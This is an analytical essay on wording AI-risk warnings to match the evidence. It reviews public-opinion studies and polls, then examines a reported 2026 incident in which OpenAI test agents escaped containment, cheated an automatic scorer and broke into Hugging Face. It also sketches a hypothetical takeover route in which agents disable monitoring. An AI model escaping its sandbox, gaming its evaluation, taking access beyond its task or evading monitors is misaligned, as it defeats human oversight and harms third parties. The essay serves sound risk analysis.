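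The questions differed as well as the texts, and Wilson's question made it easy to say yes. He asked people whether the reading had affected their concern right after they read a warning, and offered three answers that meant "more" and one that meant "less". He also recruited 20 participants from his friends and family. He believes a mass movement is essential for safe AI, and took the results as proof that opinions are easy to influence.

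His four texts cover expert opinion, AI that takes its goals too literally, an analogy with an eight-year-old who has to hire adults to run a company, and a story in which people gradually lose control. On a scale where 3 meant "much more concerned", the story scored 1.88, expert opinion 1.52, the analogy 1.36 and literal goals 1.24. With 25 readers for each text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Expert opinion ranked second here but last in the other polls, which is another reason not to rely on either ranking.

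### Familiar harms and extinction

The largest study of AI warnings tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people neglect AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

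According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but people remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. The headlines did not seem to reduce concern about those problems.

Hoes and Gilardi measured how much people worried about AI risks, not how likely they thought those risks were. Extinction would be far worse than a biased decision, so people who worry more about bias presumably think extinction is much less likely, or too distant to bother them. The experiments don't show which. Headlines also give almost no evidence for their claims, so these results show how people react to a claim, not whether they think there is evidence for it.

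Campaigners have drawn a stronger conclusion from a similar preference. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find those most likely to make people take action, such as signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the best and worst of four randomly selected messages each time.

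Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms.

This method is good for choosing between slogans, but it can't show whether a slogan works, because some theme has to come last even if people find all of them convincing. It also doesn't measure belief. Someone might agree that AI could kill everyone and still be more willing to sign a petition about her job, because she has a clearer idea of what that petition might achieve.

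Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular message pulled down the result for the whole mental-health theme. Without it, the theme had no overall tendency either way. A differently worded message about extinction might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

The lead researcher works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the team wrote the messages themselves. They are also worried about existential risk, and hope that rules against everyday harms, such as compulsory testing and independent audits, will help to prevent catastrophes too. They therefore have a reason to look for messages that work, but no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to do worse than the others.

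The researchers explain existential risk's low score partly by saying that people avoid thinking about death. That doesn't fit the other results very well, because weapons of mass destruction did better, and people in focus groups connected the theme of children with teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. People seem willing to engage with messages about death when they can picture how it might happen. The researchers also suggest that extinction has no link to personal experience, which fits the results better, but they admit they have no direct evidence for either explanation in the case of AI.

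### Changing the words but not the content

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of wording in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They tested critics' common complaint that describing AI as if it were human exaggerates its abilities. The researchers edited each of several articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

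After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, Hou and colleagues had 718 participants for these articles. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured the view that human-like language made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. The measures included who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of AI and whether it will replace workers. Like the failed attempts to show that concrete wording makes trivia more believable, this suggests that people's opinions don't depend much on word choice when the content stays the same. The researchers point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading about AI.

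Another 97 people read a "doomsday" packet of extracts warning of catastrophe, including a claim that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers wanted to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. Afterwards, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe.

The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit a change in readers' views with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society, which is overwhelming evidence of a change, and 37 for safety testing. It was inconclusive for loss of control, the question closest to extinction. The packet clearly changed readers' general opinion of AI, but it may not have changed their view of the packet's most drastic claim.

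The doomsday results are less secure than the others because Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. They also used different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and asked them in the same order for everyone. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have fallen even if readers had seen no warning. The same problem could have hidden a change in opinions about loss of control.

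### Polls of the public

Polls suggest that the public is already much more alarmed than you would expect from most of these experiments. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said "somewhat" or "very" likely.

A poll for Politico in September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, is often quoted for the same point. In it, 2,064 adults rated the risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% said this was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Those groups add up to 63%, but a "moderate risk" is not the same as a likely event, since a surgeon might describe a 5% chance of complications as moderate.

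News reports changed the claim further. Blaze Media wrote that 17% of Americans believe AI "will almost certainly" destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote that 17% are "almost certain" that it could, which means only that they are sure it is possible. Landymore's headline goes further than either statement, since the poll asked about risk, not fear.

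A third poll did measure feelings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could honestly say they were concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That claim is much milder than one about human survival, and a single accident could make it true.

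These polls appear to conflict with people's numerical estimates. A majority told YouGov that destruction was at least somewhat likely, but the median estimate in the AI Impacts polls was 11%, and college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2%. The samples and dates differ, but the form of the question is probably an important reason for the gap. YouGov's answer options were words, not percentages, and many people may call a disaster "somewhat likely" when they mean that it's likely enough to take seriously.

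Answers also depend on the period a question covers and the alternatives it offers. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. When the group asked which of five threats was most likely to cause human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Someone can think AI fairly likely to cause extinction and still choose nuclear war, but the two results, reported separately, would give very different impressions of public opinion.

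It is also hard to tell whether the warnings of September 2026 changed anyone's mind. SmarterArticles says they raised the numbers, but YouGov and Politico had asked different questions, so the rise from 53% to 63% may come from the difference in wording. In September, Quinnipiac repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. But that question didn't cover extinction, the subject of Coxon's warning.

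Distrust of AI companies doesn't seem to have led most people to dismiss the warnings. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only 26% of people in the Politico poll thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, according to Landymore. The public may believe executives about the danger but not trust them to deal with it.

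Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. But approving of a policy in a poll takes little effort. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people came to a February 2026 protest that campaigners called the largest yet about AI safety.

### What each study measured

| Study | What differed | What people judged | Main result |
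|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 22 forecasters | The outcome and the period | Probability | Sceptics gave 0.12% and 30%, the worried group 20% and 40% |
| Field, 111 AI experts | Four readings | Agreement with claims about AI; whether arguments and evidence were convincing | No significant change in views |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 attendees | Before and after a talk | Probability; whether to make the risk a priority | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
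| AI Impacts, about 570 Americans | Eleven arguments, with or without counterarguments | Probability; how compelling the argument was | Estimates mostly fell with counterarguments and rose slightly without |
| Wilson, 100 Americans | Four texts | Own change in worry and in support for regulation | 79% more concerned; no significant difference between texts |
| University of Zurich, over 10,000 people | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Worry | Present harms worried people more |
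| Trippenbach and colleagues, 1,063 Americans | 18 messages on six themes | Which message was best and worst | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Hou and colleagues, 815 Americans | Human-like or neutral wording; a separate doomsday packet | Views about AI | Wording made little difference; the packet worsened opinions of AI |

None of these studies asked sceptics whether the same evidence supported different versions of a claim. The Forecasting Research Institute varied the claim, but asked for probabilities and gave no fixed body of evidence to judge. Hou and her colleagues kept the content fixed but varied only the style. Field asked experts about the evidence, but each passage he gave them made a different claim and gave different evidence for it.

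## Wording an AI warning to fit its evidence

People have drawn very different warnings from the hacking incident that Jacob Coxon cited when he left Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents got out of the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Someone could use this to support any of five claims:

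1. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
2. Similar incidents are likely unless companies adopt better safeguards.
3. More capable agents could escape human control on a large scale.
4. AI agents could take power from humans.
5. Everyone would die.

Every claim after the first needs premises that the incident can't supply.

### What happened in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account. OpenAI had meant the agents in its test to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for its customers.

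OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on the company's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers. The most common motive in their written reasoning for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

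The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on transcripts it supplied, nearly all from a single week. They did not assess the extent of the break-in or how well the safeguards worked. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, so even a sceptic who suspects a publicity stunt has little reason left to deny that it happened. One engineer did say that OpenAI's first report read like marketing, a remark that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus passed on in July in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*.

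People disagree more about what to call the incident. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue* that there was no "rogue" agent, only an unpredictable program that OpenAI had tested carelessly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that talk of autonomy or intent lets the company avoid responsibility. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to reports that the agents "wanted" to find an answer key. Those reports were doubtful even without the word "wanted", since most of the agents already had the answers.

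"The agents went rogue" implies that they have something like a will, whereas "the agents did things nobody told them to do" describes only their behaviour. The second wording keeps everything the evidence supports, and Newport and Khlaaf would have much less to object to.

### Will it happen again?

The incident is strong evidence that similar ones are likely without better safeguards, partly because the agents repeated the behaviour. They had been leaving unauthorised messages since May. In early July, OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and wiped the messages without realising what they were. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

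To extend the claim beyond OpenAI, we have to assume that other companies will have equally capable agents and leave similar gaps. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to be as capable soon. The second assumption is that people will be careless, and there is plenty of historical evidence for that.

The words "without better safeguards" matter too, because OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and controls of its public product. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so detecting this incident was an easier test than detecting the next one will be.

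A hundredfold reduction may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that 10% of agents would attack something without the controls and 0.1% would with them. If a company runs 1,200 agents and each behaves independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still about 70% with the controls. One attacker is much easier to stop than the 120 expected without them, unless it recruits other agents.

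Sceptics about extinction risk can accept all of this. Marcus wrote in July that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test, not take over the world, and that we should expect more incidents like it. Khlaaf thinks basic engineering would have prevented this incident, which implies that companies that skip the basics will have others. People can agree that the agents need better containment without settling whether they had intentions.

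### From an escape to a takeover

"Loss of control" can describe either a short-lived incident at one company or the permanent end of human rule. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which arguably covers the July incident. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for systems outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. That definition seems not to cover the July incident, because OpenAI began stopping the agents on the day its alarm went off. Readers could therefore take OpenAI's warning of "loss-of-control incidents" to mean something that has already happened or something far worse.

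Here, a large-scale escape means one that developers can't quickly reverse. Bengio and colleagues say it requires AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. The incident gives some evidence about each condition. The agents got past several barriers without being instructed to, and they had the opportunity because OpenAI's safeguards were incomplete. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before anyone stopped them.

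The incident also weakens one reason to be less worried. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't work alone long enough for a serious loss of control. In July, agents kept projects going for days by passing work to one another.

Nothing in the incident shows that agents could survive a determined attempt to shut them down. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, the agents often got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried hard to fool the scorer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats recent tests of escape-related abilities as evidence about separate components, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

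A sceptic can reasonably accept that more capable agents *could* escape on a large scale but deny that they probably will. Like Newport, she might expect defences to improve too, because the tools for breaking into software can also find and repair its weaknesses. Someone who wants to persuade her needs evidence that attackers will improve faster than defenders.

Taking power requires more. On one proposed route, agents hide inside an AI company and disable its monitoring. They then recruit each new model as the company hands more of its work to AI. By the time they act openly, governments and armies also depend on them. This route requires agents that pursue something beyond the task they were given, and people who keep giving them authority.

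The July incident provides a little evidence about the agents' aims. OpenAI says that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might help the group, as instrumental convergence would predict. But the group had formed to beat a test, and such a goal may disappear when the test ends. A sceptic can therefore accept that the agents collected access and still doubt that future agents will want to govern anybody. The incident gives no evidence about whether armies would come to depend on AI agents.

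Even a successful takeover might leave people alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that a permanent loss of control won't always lead to extinction, and could instead lead to a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity. Claiming that a takeover would kill everyone means assuming that the AI has a reason to kill people or doesn't care whether its projects do, is able to kill them all, and has no use for survivors. The July incident has almost no bearing on these assumptions.

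The incident can still raise the probability of extinction indirectly. Suppose it leads a sceptic to double her estimate of the chance of a large-scale escape from 10% to 20%. She thinks an escape would have a 10% chance of leading to a takeover, and a takeover a 20% chance of killing everyone. Her estimate of extinction by this route rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. Someone who made the same change but put the later chances at 50% and 80% would go from 4% to 8%. They agree about what the incident showed, but their estimates differ twentyfold because they disagree about the later steps, which nobody observed in July.

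### Likelihood and confidence

A warning can be unclear about whether the danger is improbable or the evidence is poor. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its authors rate the two separately. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) defines confidence by the type, amount, quality, consistency and degree of agreement of the evidence, and likelihood as a probability. On its scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%.

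The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and doesn't use percentages. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* adopts the same system and says that both the confidence levels and the likelihood terms have "fuzzy boundaries".

One rating isn't enough, because you can hold the same probability with very different levels of confidence. You can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. You might also give a boxer a 50% chance of winning if you have never heard of either fighter, but with very low confidence, and five minutes of reading about them could move your estimate to 90%. Low confidence in a probability is a reason to look for more evidence, not to assume that the probability is low.

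Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They neither call it unlikely nor give a number, because experts disagree widely and the evidence doesn't show how AI's current abilities will develop. A journalist who shortened this to "experts warn of extreme AI risk" would lose the uncertainty about likelihood, and "no evidence of AI risk" would be just as wrong.

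Uuk and colleagues rate only the evidence, which comes from 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last question. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations.

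The reviewers state that "weakly plausible" is not a probability, but many readers will surely take it to mean "not very likely", much as people misread IARC's groups as measures of how dangerous bacon is. "Limited evidence in favour" would have been harder to misread. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it omits the Hugging Face incident. That incident partly fills the gap the reviewers found, because the agents attacked a real company rather than a simulated one, though during a test.

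Uuk and colleagues also argue that there may never be strong evidence of this kind for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would let an AI escape to see whether it can. That is a fair point, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence, since a sceptic may accept that the experiment would be unethical and still not know how it would have turned out.

With likelihood and confidence kept apart, a writer could word the five claims like this:

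| Claim | Wording that fits the July evidence |
|---|---|
| The break-in | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to (very high confidence). |
| More incidents | Similar break-ins are likely if companies test agents this capable without stronger isolation and monitoring (high confidence). |
| Large-scale escape | More capable agents might escape in ways that developers couldn't quickly reverse. Any estimate of the probability deserves low confidence. |
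| Taking power | Escaped agents might gain lasting power if they had aims beyond their tasks and institutions depended on them. The incident is weak evidence about their aims and none about the institutions. |
| Extinction | Some experts think that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. Their case rests mainly on theory, and the incident adds little to it. |

The last two are poor slogans. A campaigner who wants a punchier one has to find better evidence or say that she is giving her own opinion.

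### Acting without believing

Someone can think that a disaster probably won't happen and still pay to prevent it. If a precaution would remove a risk completely, it is worth taking when

probability × loss > cost of the precaution

Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the formula should use the reduction in probability. Suppose an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance of an incident like July's in the next year, and that it would cost $50 million. Better monitoring would cost $2 million and lower the chance to 5%. That would save an average of $7.5 million (15% of $50 million), so the company should buy the monitoring even though it thinks an incident is unlikely.

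The same calculation works for extinction, at least while the numbers stay moderate. Suppose a sceptic gives extinction from AI a 1 in 1,000 chance and thinks a set of safety rules would reduce that chance by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the rules would save 800,000 lives on average. If society is willing to spend $1 million to save a life, the rules are worth having if they cost less than $800 billion. For a sceptic who starts at one in a million, the limit is $800 million. She might consistently support compulsory incident reports and oppose a worldwide ban on larger models.

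Marcus shows that this happens outside arithmetic. He denied that the agents had any motive to take over, but still wanted the industry to slow down or pause, and to be liable for the harm it causes.

A well-known objection to multiplying probabilities by losses is that a large enough loss would justify anything. Suppose we count everyone who might ever live, which could be ten million billion people. A precaution that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, worth $10 billion at the same rate. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save an enormous number of lives by magic. However little you believe him, he can raise the number until the multiplication favours handing over your wallet.

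One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but a company could get around any limit by dividing a risk into smaller ones. If the limit were 1 in a million, the company could divide a 1 in 100,000 risk into twenty risks of 1 in 2 million and ignore them all.

A better response is that precautions carry tiny risks of their own. A ban on AI research might delay a cure for the next pandemic, or move the work to a country where it is done less carefully. If we can't tell whether a measure lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion or raises it by that much, we can't decide whether to adopt it by multiplying that probability by a vast loss. The calculation is useful only when we have some evidence of whether the measure raises or lowers the risk, and roughly by how much. We also have to consider other uses for the money, since preventing pandemics or nuclear war might save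 more lives.

None of this helps a sceptic dismiss someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction above 10%. His case for precaution doesn't depend on a tiny probability or an astronomical number of future people. A sceptic who rejects it has to dispute his estimate, or show that the proposed precaution wouldn't work or that its downsides would be too great.

Weak evidence therefore supports some kinds of action better than others. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. Uuk and colleagues recommend better tests and monitoring, and warn regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. Better tests and monitoring would show whether the danger is small, and a government can reverse them if it is.

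### Should a warning lead with the mild claim or the extreme one?

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about what to tell the public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction, and they advise campaigners to begin with harms that people already care about. They argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no mass movement. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

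Yudkowsky and Soares put the extreme claim in the title of their book, which suits their demand that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence. Harm to jobs or teenagers can't justify such a ban on its own. A campaigner who used only the Hugging Face incident could make a good case for better isolation, monitoring and compulsory reporting. To argue for a worldwide halt, she would have to defend a much more extreme claim.

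Beginning with a familiar harm is not dishonest in itself, because people can sincerely worry about both jobs and extinction and don't have to state every belief at once. It becomes deceptive if the speaker conceals her main reason for wanting a policy, or changes the subject when asked how bad she thinks things could get. Trippenbach and colleagues have concealed nothing themselves, since they published their reasoning, including their belief that the existential risk is real, but someone who signs a petition about jobs may never see their paper.

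Their advice to tell vivid stories of present harm is harder to defend. They recommend such stories because people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They accept that the Raine case leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and they recommend stories like it regardless of how common the harm is. Such a story could be true and still leave a false impression. A campaigner could avoid this by adding how often the harm occurs, or by admitting that nobody knows.

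Stating an extreme claim plainly lets listeners know what the speaker thinks. If Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, a book called *AI Could Cause Problems* would mislead people about their view. But a sincere claim can go beyond its evidence. Even Max Harms, who defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't think it should leave a lay reader as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares are. They could have stated their belief just as frankly and added that a short book can't fully justify it.

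The most tempting form of dishonesty is to make a strong claim, defend a weaker one, and then return to the strong one. A campaigner says that AI will kill everyone. When a sceptic asks for evidence, he replies that he only means companies can't control their agents, and points to Hugging Face. The sceptic agrees that this is a problem, and the campaigner goes back to saying that we are all going to die, as though she had agreed to that too. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this move the motte-and-bailey, after a type of castle in which people lived in the open yard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked.

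Making both a mild claim and a strong one is a fault only if the same person makes both and treats support for the mild claim as support for the strong one. If one campaigner warns about break-ins and another about extinction, neither is responsible for the other's argument.

Sceptics can also move from an easily defended claim to a reassurance it doesn't support. Newport starts with the mild claim that a language model has no malicious intent, then tells most readers that there is "not much to personally worry about". That doesn't follow, because a program without malice can still do a great deal of damage. He argues separately that the real problem was OpenAI's carelessness, but a careless company with a powerful program isn't reassuring. He was also writing in July, before anyone had reported that hundreds of agents were working together.

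A speaker who holds both a mild and an extreme view can say which evidence supports each. She might say, "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, mostly because of arguments about what superintelligence would do. The Hugging Face break-in raised my estimate only slightly, but it convinced me that companies aren't testing their agents safely." A sceptic can then reject her 10% estimate and still help her make agent testing safer.
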